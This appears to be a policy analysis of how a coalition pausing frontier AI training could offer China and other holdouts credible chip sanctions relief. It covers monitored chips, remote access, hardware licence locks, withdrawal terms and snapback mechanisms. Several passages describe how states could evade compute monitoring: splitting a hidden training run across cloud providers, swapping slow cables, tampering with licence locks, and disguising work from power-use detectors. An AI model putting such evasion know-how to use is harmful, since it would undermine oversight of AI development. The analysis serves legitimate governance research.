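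If the United States will not negotiate over chips, China cannot regain access to them by pausing. In the formula, *q* then equals *p*, and more pressure cannot make compliance worthwhile. McGuire's plan survives this objection because he expects China to bargain for American restraint rather than for chips. He predicts that if China were far behind and frightened of American AI, it would accept limits on itself to get "even modest constraints" on the United States.

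Cold War history gives this some support. Western governments kept technology embargoes on the Soviet bloc throughout the decades of nuclear treaties, so two rivals can limit their weapons while one still denies the other technology. But the first treaty to cap long-range missiles came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. McGuire, by contrast, wants to negotiate from a wide and growing lead, and he expects China to have "little leverage". He sees this imbalance as an advantage, since China would fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help punish it.

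That strengthens the threat without making the promise of relief more credible. If China were two years behind and still cut off from chips, it could not punish the United States for breaking the agreement. It would have to trust the United States to limit its lead, even though stated US policy was to maximise it. Washington also does not need a stronger threat, because after four years of controls China can hardly doubt that the United States will withhold chips.

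The plan also assumes that Washington would hold out against Chinese retaliation, but it recently yielded in the H20 episode. McGuire's estimate of 18 to 24 months is an expert's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. His account of Chinese motives is more persuasive. If Beijing does use safety talks to ask for chips, offering them without firm conditions would reward it for talking. That is a good reason to make relief conditional on verified limits, but McGuire's agenda would exclude relief even if limits were verified.

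### Leverage first, relief later

Some supporters of a pause defend the controls, arguing that China will agree to stop only if it would otherwise lose the race. If America lets China catch up in computing power first, they say, China will have no reason to sign. They think America should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty, as a state would with its weapons. They add that the diplomatic damage was done in 2022, and that easing the controls now would give up the advantage without restoring trust.

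Coercion theory largely supports the argument that denying chips creates leverage, since a target that already has its chips cannot gain them by pausing. But the coalition must then be willing to give up that leverage by lifting the controls in return for a pause, and US policy has never included this step. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed controls to obtain a pause. The United States cannot both keep the largest possible lead and trade it for a pause, and a target that has heard only about keeping the lead has little reason to expect relief.

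Critics also reply that a deal takes trust as well as leverage, and that trust is much scarcer between Washington and Beijing. Withdrawing a hostile measure restores some trust, but leaves less than if the measure had never been taken. The controls also continue to do harm, since the November rule brought a new threat of countermeasures. But Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that unilateral easing earns little goodwill. Both sides of this debate could accept controls that stay in force until a pause begins, with published terms for lifting them. They would then disagree about whether Washington would honour those terms.

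### Denial without consent

The coalition's other option is to offer no relief. If denial alone can keep a state away from the frontier, the coalition doesn't need to make a credible promise of relief. Chinese chip production is the main test of whether denial alone can do this.

The output figures support the case for denial. According to Rhodium Group, American officials privately put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell processors by July of that year. Much of the disagreement over Huawei came from chips with logic dies made in Taiwan, which two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, had ordered from TSMC and passed to Huawei. Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2026 still puts Huawei far behind Nvidia. McGuire's 2% figure supports the same conclusion, though it uses a different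 comparison. He also reports that Chinese companies and officials repeatedly call the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

China is eight months behind by McGuire's own estimate, though with so little production of its own it should be many years behind. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by buying, renting and smuggling foreign chips, and by using them efficiently, as DeepSeek did. McGuire replies that every loophole is a policy choice and that Washington could close them all. The Carnegie Endowment was less hopeful in May 2025. It observed that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and that it might move next to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to its licence list.

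Closing other gaps in the controls depends on allies. As of mid-2025, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Netherlands' ASML could still service machines that Chinese factories used to make advanced chips. Denial also speeds up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that would make it ineffective. Rhodium Group says that the 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market. Some of that dominance came from Beijing keeping Nvidia's chips out, and domestic chipmakers may not be able to meet all of the market's demand even if they lead it.

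Denial provides only a limited amount of time, which matters for a pause. McGuire's lead is between two sides that are both still advancing. If the coalition stopped at the frontier, a state two years behind would reach it in two years at its present pace. Tighter denial would slow that state down, perhaps a great deal if the computing needed for each advance kept growing. But a decade-long pause would require China either to agree or to fall further behind every year. A smaller country with no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be much easier to hold back.

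The coalition would also have to withstand the target's retaliation for as long as the denial lasted. In 2025, the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again about three months after China imposed export controls on seven rare earths.

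## What a pause coalition could give back without undoing the pause

Iran's sanctions relief came mostly as oil revenue, which can't itself enrich uranium. Iran could have spent the money on centrifuges, but it would still have had to build and run them under inspection. Chips are a more dangerous form of relief because the target could use them directly to train a forbidden model.

Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in their draft agreement. The last column below gives the time each cluster would need, at the same speed, for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of the largest known run as of mid-2026.

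| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 8 weeks |

A coalition enforcing a freeze at the frontier could return 10,000 chips and have more than a year to react if the target misused them. Under the stricter cap, it would have about a day. The coalition can safely return more chips under a looser pause, as long as better training methods do not make smaller runs dangerous.

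The added danger also depends on the chips the target already has. China could break the stricter cap with its existing stock, so new chips would let it train larger models sooner but would not give it the ability to cheat. A country without a large data centre would gain that ability from its first big shipment.

The coalition could attach restrictions to the chips it returns, but that would make them worth less to the target. In the earlier numerical example, the target lost 100 from denial and valued its training runs at 40, and it complied because it saw only a 10% chance that denial would continue afterwards. Suppose relief now restores only half of what denial took away. If the target complied, it would lose 50 if the coalition kept its word and 100 if it did not, an expected loss of 55. If it refused, its expected loss from denial would be 95, but it would keep training runs worth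 40, for a net loss of 55. The two losses are equal, so the target would have no reason to comply even though it thinks the coalition would probably keep its word.

### What a holdout would get by joining

Scher and colleagues describe in the most detail what a state would gain by accepting a pause. Under their draft, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A member could keep its data centres, buy more chips and run existing models if a new Coalition Technical Body monitored its larger clusters. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body could exempt larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

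Joining would also restore access to everyday goods. Non-members would need permission to buy any advanced chip, including the processors in phones and laptops. Members could trade those processors without restriction.

In return, a new member would have to register every large cluster within 120 days and admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, which would keep that knowledge even if relations later broke down. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. This would hold back Nvidia too, but a member whose chips were a generation behind would have little chance to catch up.

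The draft does not oblige anyone to sell chips to a member. A presumption of approval only means that the technical body will normally allow a sale a supplier wants to make, and no article would stop the supplier's government from keeping its own export controls. The Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, could also limit annual global production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues intend such a limit to leave room for replacements and modest growth. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so a member that received no new ones would gradually lose most of what it had gained.

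Whether the coalition owes its members continued supply depends on what it took away. In Pauly's terms, guaranteed deliveries would be a carrot, so the coalition owes only permission to buy. This argument is weaker when the same agreement limits both world chip production and a member's research into making its own chips, because permission is then of little use without a willing seller. To convince holdouts that it would keep its promise, the coalition would probably have to commit at least to replacing worn-out chips.

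Members would regain the freedom to train frontier models only when the pause ended. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending it. Research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, would need a record of success over several years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superhuman AI. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring would also have to be in place. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and expect that meeting the conditions could take decades.

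Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds problems with such conditions. Governments might disagree with a council of experts about how much risk is acceptable. If the global project needed a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out. Earlier treaties offer little guidance, since none of the eight treaties or treaty regimes Finke surveyed sets conditions for the whole agreement to lapse.

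Finke recommends a five-year term instead. During that time, a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A target would at least know when the limits were due for review. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

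### What it would lose by leaving

A member of the institute's proposed coalition could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. The clause makes no exception for equipment the state made itself or owned before it joined.

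After leaving, the state could still face "Protective Actions" if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A government that took such action would have to declare the conditions for stopping, commit to stop once the target met them, and not use the action as a pretext for regime change. This is a clearer promise of restraint than any the draft contains about chips.

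The barriers to leaving exist because if one country left to build superintelligence, others might follow. Some people who have run war games of such agreements report that the agreements often break down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

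But these terms weaken the coalition's promise to a holdout. If the coalition stopped delivering chips after the holdout joined, the new member's main legal remedy would be to leave, which would mean losing the chips it already had. The withdrawal clause treats a state cheated of its relief the same as one that wants to race ahead. Iran, by contrast, had reserved the right to stop complying if sanctions returned. A coalition member could also use a dispute procedure, but the Executive Council would decide the case, and the governments on the Council might be the ones withholding the chips.

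The institute's earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same withdrawal clause but gives authority to a different body. A departing state would surrender its clusters to control approved by a new international agency. The agency's council would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Any member state could block an amendment to the treaty. Under the November 2025 version, the United States and China can amend the agreement by themselves, which Scher and colleagues chose so that the coalition could respond quickly. A holdout would have more reason to worry about this version, because two governments could change the terms after it had joined.

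The drafters do not claim much authority on these points. In the earlier treaty's annotations, they admit they are "not well-versed in international law". One drafter of the later agreement has since expressed little confidence in its specific withdrawal terms and expects governments to negotiate them heavily. The same drafter defends the general design, arguing that it assumes leaders who already fear superhuman AI. States outside the agreement would then get no chips and might have their AI projects disrupted, so refusing to join or leaving would look unattractive.

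That defence concerns what a state loses by refusing. In the formula for complying, it raises *p* and *d* but does not lower *q*, the chance that denial continues after the target complies. A critic of the draft asked why a superpower would give a body authority it could never take back. A smaller state would similarly worry that it could lose everything by leaving and would have little influence if it stayed.

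Finke proposes a milder exit, with four months' notice and no duty to surrender chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. A state would risk less by joining on these terms, but it could also stockpile chips as a member and then leave with them.

### Monitored chips for running existing models

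The forms of relief differ in how much they are worth, how a target could misuse them and how fast the coalition could withdraw them. The first four involve AI computing. The ratings below are judgements.

| Form of relief | Value to the target | Main misuse | Speed of withdrawal | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips on its own territory | High, if it mainly wants to run models | Forbidden training | Immediate for new deliveries, slow for chips already there | Yes, with inspectors on site |
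| Rented computing abroad | Moderate | Disguised training split among providers | Almost immediate | Yes |
| Chips that need a licence to run | High, if it trusts whoever issues the licence | Tampering with the lock | When the current licence runs out | No |
| Chipmaking equipment | Highest for a state with its own chip industry | An independent supply of AI chips | Months or years | Yes, but controls on its use are less mature |
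| Ordinary chips, tariff cuts and shared benefits | Varies widely | Extra income for smuggled AI chips | Days for tariffs, slower for some other benefits | Yes |

Monitored chips are the main relief in the institute's draft. They would let a country use AI throughout its economy but not train more capable systems. Inspectors would watch the data centre continuously, with help from tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully.

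Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow network cables, which would let them answer users' questions but make large training runs impractical. This would work because, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. To cheat, the owner would have to replace the cables, which an inspector could notice. However, Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier systems, but slow cables will give less protection if such methods keep improving.

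In one set of tests, software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time from signs such as power use and network traffic. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested this method against an operator who disguises the work.

Running existing models carries some risk, because a capable model can help design a better one. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since, and it is harder to verify what a model is working on than whether someone is training a new one.

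Monitoring could also make the relief less reliable for an honest target. If the technical body decided it could no longer verify a site's activities, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. A country could pay for 100,000 chips, break no rules, and still lose the use of them because monitoring techniques had fallen behind.

Ansari rates inspections as ready to deploy now, although they need a lot of staff. Checking a chip's location should soon be possible too. Servers at known places would send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. One estimate puts the cost of such a system below $1 million over several years. The system could reveal that a shipment had moved to a hidden site, but someone would still have to recover the chips.

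### Remote access

Renting computers in another country would give the target computing power without giving it chips. Such rentals are already common, and the provider can close an account almost immediately. Under the institute's draft, even non-members could rent monitored chips in member states, although Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could also ban this.

The November 2026 American rule on foreign data centres has made remote access a more useful concession, because Washington could now ease the rule without sending any chips to China.

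A customer could try to hide a forbidden run by splitting it among several providers, so the providers would have to share information about their customers' identities. Ansari thinks each provider can check identities fairly easily but that coordinating with the others is harder.

Rented computing appeals to the coalition because it is easy to cut off, but that would also make the target wary of relying on it. A government might accept it for research or translation but would hesitate to run hospitals or a power grid on computers that a rival could disconnect. It would also be sending sensitive data abroad. Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where a host could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. Placing the rented computers in a neutral country could reassure the target slightly, because the coalition would need the host's cooperation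 to cut off access.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Hardware licences would let the target keep chips at home while the coalition kept a way to stop them. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, a regulator would send the chip a signed licence for a set amount of computation. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would check the signature and count down as the chip worked. When the allowance ran out, they would block essential parts of the chip until a new licence arrived. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another scheme, from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

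A licence could also allow only a fixed amount of training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such caps among their tools for pausing AI, but concede that some of their proposed mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development. The review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the switches would take another four years to become widespread. A coalition offering relief to one country could supply new chips with the switch built in, so it would not have to wait for widespread adoption. If work began at the end of 2026, those chips might arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips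 in one or two years if the coalition was already tracking them, but they judge that chip security has progressed little since 2024.

Even if the lock can be built, the coalition could use it to disable licensed chips after the target has complied. A state that received ordinary chips could keep using them if the coalition broke its promise. The lock therefore makes relief safer for the coalition to provide, but also easier to withdraw. Ansari expects many states to reject an arrangement that gives one authority so much power over them.

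Several governments could share the power, but the result would depend on whether the target's chips stay on or shut off when those governments disagree. If all of them had to approve each renewal, any one could shut the chips down. If all of them had to agree to switch the chips off, a single friendly government could protect the target even after it had cheated. A majority vote would fall between the two. Ansari calls shared control over training runs speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when a government fails to respond.

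### Chipmaking equipment

A country such as China might value chipmaking machines more than chips. With enough machines, it could make its own chips, and a later ban would hurt it much less. That would weaken the coalition's main means of enforcing the pause.

Scher and colleagues therefore treat equipment more strictly than chips, even among members. Every transfer would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the recipient might divert the machines or leave the coalition. They particularly fear that a country will join, build a complete supply chain and then withdraw. Chips lose their value within a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer.

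The coalition would keep some influence over chipmaking machines after delivering them, because foreign companies service them and supply the parts. Stopping that support would probably reduce a factory's output over months or years, which is far too slow to prevent a training run. Equipment for older chips would be safer to offer. It would help the target's car and electronics industries, although engineers might find ways to adapt it to make more advanced chips.

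### Goods that cannot train a model

The ordinary advanced chips that the draft would withhold from non-members are more like Iran's oil than AI chips are. A country could earn a great deal by making phones and cars with them but would find it hard to use them to train a frontier model, so the coalition could restore this trade in full with little danger to the pause. But it would first have to withhold ordinary chips from the target's whole economy, which would harm many more people and businesses and give the target stronger grounds to retaliate.

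Tariff cuts need no new technology or inspectors. The target could spend the extra income on smuggled AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But many countries could afford smuggled chips without the tariff cuts, so the added risk seems modest.

If the coalition had imposed the tariffs for some other reason, cutting them would compensate the target for pausing. In the earlier example of a doubtful promise, the target refused because complying was worth 35 to it and its training runs were worth 40. A tariff cut worth 10 would change its decision, as long as the target trusted the cut to last. If the coalition never intended to restore any chips, the tariff cut would have to be worth more than 40 by itself.

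Shared benefits from AI could serve the same purpose. Members could pool computing resources, as Scher and colleagues suggest for an early stage of cooperation, so that countries could benefit from AI without building their own programmes. They could also share medicines that AI helped discover, which nobody could use to train AI or take back. The earlier treaty draft leaves out joint investment on the grounds that governments would find it especially hard to agree on a common plan for AI's future.

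These benefits might appeal to a government that fears depending on foreign chips, as Beijing seemed to when it held back most of the H200s. Tariff cuts would not create that dependence, but they would be no harder to reverse than chip sales. Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods the same day it restricted the H20.

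## Exit terms that would make the promise of relief last

Whether the coalition returns chips, rents out computing power or cuts tariffs, the target will want to know how long the relief will last. Earlier cases suggest six exit terms, each responding to something that went wrong.

| Exit term | Problem in an earlier case |
|---|---|
| A demand limited to the pause and separate from other disputes | Washington said sanctions on Iraq should outlast its disarmament |
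| A published test of compliance | Iraq destroyed its weapons but could not prove it |
| Relief in stages | Iran made its largest nuclear concessions before it got its largest reward |
| A legal basis harder to revoke than a licence or waiver | One president ended Iran's relief in 2018 without a vote |
| Commitments from other supplier states and from legislatures | Europe could not keep up trade with Iran alone |
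| A limited snapback that requires an outside finding of breach | Any one of several governments could restore the UN sanctions on Iran |

No government has offered this package for chips, so the evidence for it comes from other kinds of sanctions.

### A demand that stops at the pause

The coalition would list everything the target must do in one document, and every demand would concern frontier training. Members with complaints about arms sales or human rights would pursue them with other tools, such as financial sanctions. *Learning from the JCPOA Experience*, a study based on interviews with people involved in the Iran talks, treats this kind of separation as essential to the 2015 agreement.

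The target would also want protection against sanctions being reimposed under a new justification. Pauly writes that North Korea has reason to wonder whether its nuclear sanctions would return as missile or human rights sanctions after a deal. Washington could easily do the same with chip controls, because it has already justified them on several grounds.

A promise never to deny chips for any other reason would not be believable, since no government would keep supplying a country that had just attacked it. A promise with a short list of exceptions, such as an armed attack on a coalition member, would be more convincing. Even with these exceptions, members that care more about another dispute would give up their strongest tool, and some might refuse to join on those terms.

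### A test that the target can pass

No state can prove that it has no hidden data centre. If relief depended on such proof, a suspicious coalition member could delay it forever. A fairer deal would tie relief to acts that the target can perform and inspectors can confirm, such as declaring its large clusters, admitting inspectors and stopping named training runs. A hidden site would still be a breach if someone found it, but the possibility of one would not delay relief.

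Records can narrow the remaining doubt. Scher and colleagues suggest comparing declared clusters with several years of chipmakers' sales records, which foreign inspectors could spot-check. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, tracking chips, limiting transfers and halting production at factories that nobody can track are together technically sufficient today to bring the relevant chips under control. A lower training cap makes this harder, because smaller hidden sites begin to matter. A freeze at the frontier would therefore be easier to verify than a cap of 10^24 operations, and sanctions relief under a freeze would be less likely to stall.

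Chips might eventually provide some of the proof of compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could let buyers show they are meeting the conditions of an export licence. Until such hardware is ready, an agreement would depend on inspectors.

The inspectors' reports should also be limited in scope. The head of the IAEA has reported on Iran's compliance with the JCPOA separately from older questions about its nuclear material. A body monitoring a pause could likewise issue one report on compliance with the current pause and another on past training runs and smuggled chips. The next stage of relief would depend only on the first. This would have eased some of Iran's fear of endless inquiries, although investigating past activity can uncover a current violation.

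### Relief in stages and the last step

Suppose the coalition places a value of 100 on the sanctions it would lift, and the target places the same value on the concessions it would make. Each side values what it would receive at 150, so both gain 50 from a completed exchange. If they exchange everything in a single step, the side that moves first can lose 100. If they divide the exchange into five equal steps, the first mover hands over 20 and waits for the other side to do the same before continuing, so it never risks more than 20.

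Each completed step leaves both sides 10 better off. If the second mover cheats at the first step, it saves 20 but loses four later gains of 10, so it does better by continuing. If it cheats at the last step, it saves 20 and loses nothing. A first mover that expects this will not take the last step, which makes the fourth step the last one. In theory, the same reasoning can then rule out each earlier step and stop the exchange from starting.

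Making each step smaller than the last helps. With these numbers, cheating is never worthwhile if each step is at most a third of what remains, so the sides would exchange 33, then 22, then 15. But 13 would still be outstanding after five such steps, and the exchange would never finish. The largest amount at risk in any one step would also rise from 20 to 33.

Governments do complete such exchanges, because they care about later dealings. Iran's instalments under the 2013 interim deal may have worked partly because both sides wanted a larger agreement afterwards. A pause has a similar advantage because it needs no fixed final delivery. The target has to keep pausing and its chips keep wearing out, so the coalition can supply replacements for as long as the pause lasts. The last step is hardest when it requires something irreversible, such as dismantling a factory.

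The figure of 20 also assumes that nobody can take back a completed step. Whether chip relief can be taken back depends on its form. The next table shows what happens if one side breaks the deal after three steps.

| Form of relief | The target breaks the pause | The coalition breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | The target keeps chips worth 60 | The target keeps chips worth 60 but misses the remaining 40 |
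| Remote access | The target loses access worth 60 within a day | The target loses access worth 60 within a day |

If the coalition delivers chips, it bears most of the risk, because a target that cheats can go on training with them for years. Remote access shifts the risk to the target, which can lose access even if it hasn't cheated. The target's exposure grows from 20 after the first step to 100 after the fifth, so stages protect it much less than the simple example implies. If it lost access, the target could resume training, but it could not take back what inspectors had learned.

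People interviewed for *Learning from the JCPOA Experience* pointed to the same mismatch in the Iran deal. Washington could easily reverse many of its commitments, while some of Iran's, such as modifying the Arak reactor, were close to permanent. A coalition could avoid this by matching each concession with relief that is about as hard to reverse. It might offer remote access to chips in return for a freeze on training, since either side could quickly undo its part, and deliver chips when the target discloses its sites or dismantles equipment.

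### Making a broken promise expensive

Stages limit what a party can lose, but they do not make a strong party want to keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies an extreme form of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if it alone had AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. The paper is not about sanctions relief, but a coalition that controls the chip supply would also have to persuade a weaker state that it would not exploit that control.

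They describe four kinds of cost a state can use to support a promise, and "foreclosure guarantees", which remove its ability to break the promise. The last column extends these ideas to chip relief.

| Method | When the state pays | Possible use in chip relief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public promise by national leaders |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building a centre to verify the pause |
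| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running an office that manages relief |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a neutral country |
| Foreclosure guarantees | It gives up the option to break its promise | Delivering chips that it cannot disable |

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs would do little to reassure a rival. An aggressive government wants its rival to stand down at least as much as a restrained one, so it would incur these costs too. A coalition that meant to cheat might likewise build an impressive verification centre.

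Such spending can still solve practical problems. Pauly proposes a separate US office for sanctions relief, which would explain the new rules to companies and check whether trade had actually resumed. From 2009 to 2019, the Treasury's sanctions office listed twice as many people, organisations, ships and aircraft as it removed. A relief office might have helped the banks that hesitated over Iran in 2016, though it would not prove good faith. It could also help prevent a target from being punished by mistake after it has complied. German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940 after the city had surrendered, because the order to hold off reached the air base too late.

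Tying hands works in Patell and Guest's model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, but they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found such penalties can make assurances credible. Washington also has little practice at public assurance. Pauly counts, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in its published national security strategies.

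A penalty that is large enough now may become too small if power shifts. Suppose the coalition would gain 30 by withholding the rest of the relief but would face a penalty of 40, so it keeps its promise. Three years into the pause, the target's chips have aged and it has less to retaliate with, so the gain from withholding relief has risen to 60 and the same penalty no longer protects the target. In the case that Patell and Guest study, the gain could be world domination, and they doubt that any politically acceptable penalty could match it. The coalition would usually gain less by breaking a promise about chips, so ordinary penalties are more likely to work, especially if its own members have paused too.

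A "type shift" is a change in a government's aims. It can happen when an election replaces a leader, or when the same leader gains power and may want more. If one president makes a sacrifice to show good faith, that is therefore little evidence of what the next will do, as Iran discovered in 2018. Regular diplomacy can renew an assurance but cannot bind future leaders.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A state could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its word. But if the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the state could "bide its time" and break its promise the next day, which is the last-step problem again. They suggest a deposit that never has to be returned because its owner can keep using it. The United States could house many of its own AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If the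 United States reneged, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

A pause coalition could adapt the idea by letting the host shut down the deposited chips if the coalition withheld relief without cause. Giving the chips to the target would be riskier, since the target might use them to train a forbidden model. The deposit could grow along with the temptation to cheat. But the host would have to defy the world's strongest military power, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

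The prospects are better when rivals are uncertain about American intentions, because moderate reassurance may then be enough. The reassurance also need not last forever if the rival expects its position to improve. For example, a target might accept ten years of protection if it expected to depend less on foreign chips by then.

### A firmer legal basis

Licences and short suspensions are a weak basis for lasting relief. In early November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but only until 10 January 2027 (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). China then extended its own waivers of some export controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Such short extensions preserve each government's leverage over the other but leave companies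 with little to rely on.

A treaty would be firmer but needs the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. People involved in the Iran talks suggested a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and binds the government more firmly at home than a president's signature does. For chips, such an agreement could require BIS to approve sales to a complying target for as long as inspectors certified the pause. A president who wanted to end the relief would have to get Congress to change the law or else break it. A later Congress could still repeal it, so the agreement would need support from both parties. By this account, the Obama administration concentrated on persuading Democrats and paid less attention to Republicans, which later helped Trump exploit their discontent.

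Advance notice would protect the target even if the law changed. The 2021 National Interest article *A Withdrawal ‘Grace Period’ Can Revive the Iran Nuclear Deal* proposed a delay of one or two years before sanctions could return if Iran had not breached the deal. It modeled the delay on the year's notice the United States had to give before leaving the World Health Organization. With chips, a two-year delay would give the target time to receive existing orders and find other suppliers. The delay would add little risk for the coalition, because it would not apply if the target broke the pause.

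The article acknowledges that a president could ignore the delay and reimpose sanctions, though with greater diplomatic and legal consequences. It also quotes former Obama official Gary Samore, who suggested insuring companies against the return of sanctions. A coalition could insure cloud companies and chip buyers in the same way, which would reassure businesses and make the coalition pay if it reimposed restrictions.

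### Promises from suppliers and legislatures

In the earlier example, five separate decisions by supplier governments cut the chance of full relief from 90% to 59%. A single joint decision would keep it at 90%. The coalition should therefore settle its internal disputes before it makes an offer. Otherwise, the lead negotiator may have to seek approval from The Hague and Tokyo after the target has complied, and either could refuse the promised relief.

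When governments decide on relief jointly, one government's withdrawal can end all of it. The United States could reduce that danger by promising in writing not to use its foreign direct product rule against allied sales while inspectors certify the pause. If a later president stopped Nvidia's shipments, Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the target's machines. They might stop anyway to protect their American business, as European companies did in Iran, but the promise would remove Washington's legal claim over their sales.

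Legislatures need a role other than blocking relief. Pauly advises the US Congress to keep presidential waivers in its sanctions laws, and suggests that some sanctions expire automatically. An expiry date would spare politicians from voting to reward an adversary. But the ban would then end whether or not training stopped, so the target could just wait. The coalition could avoid this by starting the countdown to expiry only when inspectors certify the pause. The ban might then lapse after 60 days unless the legislature voted to keep it. This would resemble the review law Congress passed before the 2015 Iran deal.

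### A snapback with an outside judge

The coalition needs a quick way to withdraw relief if the target cheats, and the target needs protection against false accusations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the complaint, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. A smaller state would still be judged by those who control its chips.

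The National Interest article proposed that sanctions on Iran return immediately only if a simple majority of the deal's participants found a serious breach. That is fairer than letting one government decide, but the participants would still have a stake in the outcome. A coalition could instead let a technical body decide whether a serious breach had occurred, with senior inspectors from countries that have neither chipmakers nor frontier AI companies. The body would still need intelligence from the major powers and would have to check it carefully.

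Such a body may also be too slow, since a large cluster could pass the 10^24 cap in about a day. The terms could therefore let the coalition suspend remote access and new deliveries immediately, but for no more than, say, 14 days. Relief would then resume unless the body had found a breach. If the alarm was false, the target would lose at most two weeks of access rather than everything.

The penalty should fit the offence. An unexplained gap in a data centre's records might delay the next delivery, while a forbidden training run would stop all relief. If every violation ended the whole deal, a target that had committed a small one would have little reason to avoid a large one. Patell and Guest compare the UN snapback to an automatic punishment. They note that if such a punishment can be halted, a powerful state can escape it, but if it can't be, a false alarm could be disastrous.

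The target would need a remedy too. If the body found that the coalition had withheld relief without cause, the target could suspend matching obligations or claim from the deposit. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher arrangement for the two largest powers, in which each could permanently shut down the other's large clusters. China might accept that arrangement. A small holdout would never get the power to shut down American data centres, so it would have to rely on the deposit or the other suppliers for protection.

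### Relief that is safe to give and worth having

The coalition wants relief it can cancel after a breach, but the target will discount anything the coalition can cancel at will. Suppose the target values lasting access to delivered chips at 100, lasting remote access at 60, and its training runs at 40. It sees a 10% chance that the coalition will wrongly withhold the chips and a 50% chance that the coalition will wrongly cut off remote access. It is sure that denial will continue if it refuses.

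| Relief offered | Expected value to the target | Value the coalition cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | 90 | 100 |
| Remote access | 30 | 0 |
| Half of each | 60 | 50 |
| Remote access with a 25% chance of wrongful cut-off | 45 | 0 |

A mixture of remote access and delivered chips works, and with these numbers slightly more than a sixth of the relief must be delivered chips. Remote access alone is perfectly safe for the coalition, but the target refuses it because 30 is less than 40. Delivered chips alone would persuade the target but leave the coalition with nothing to take back.

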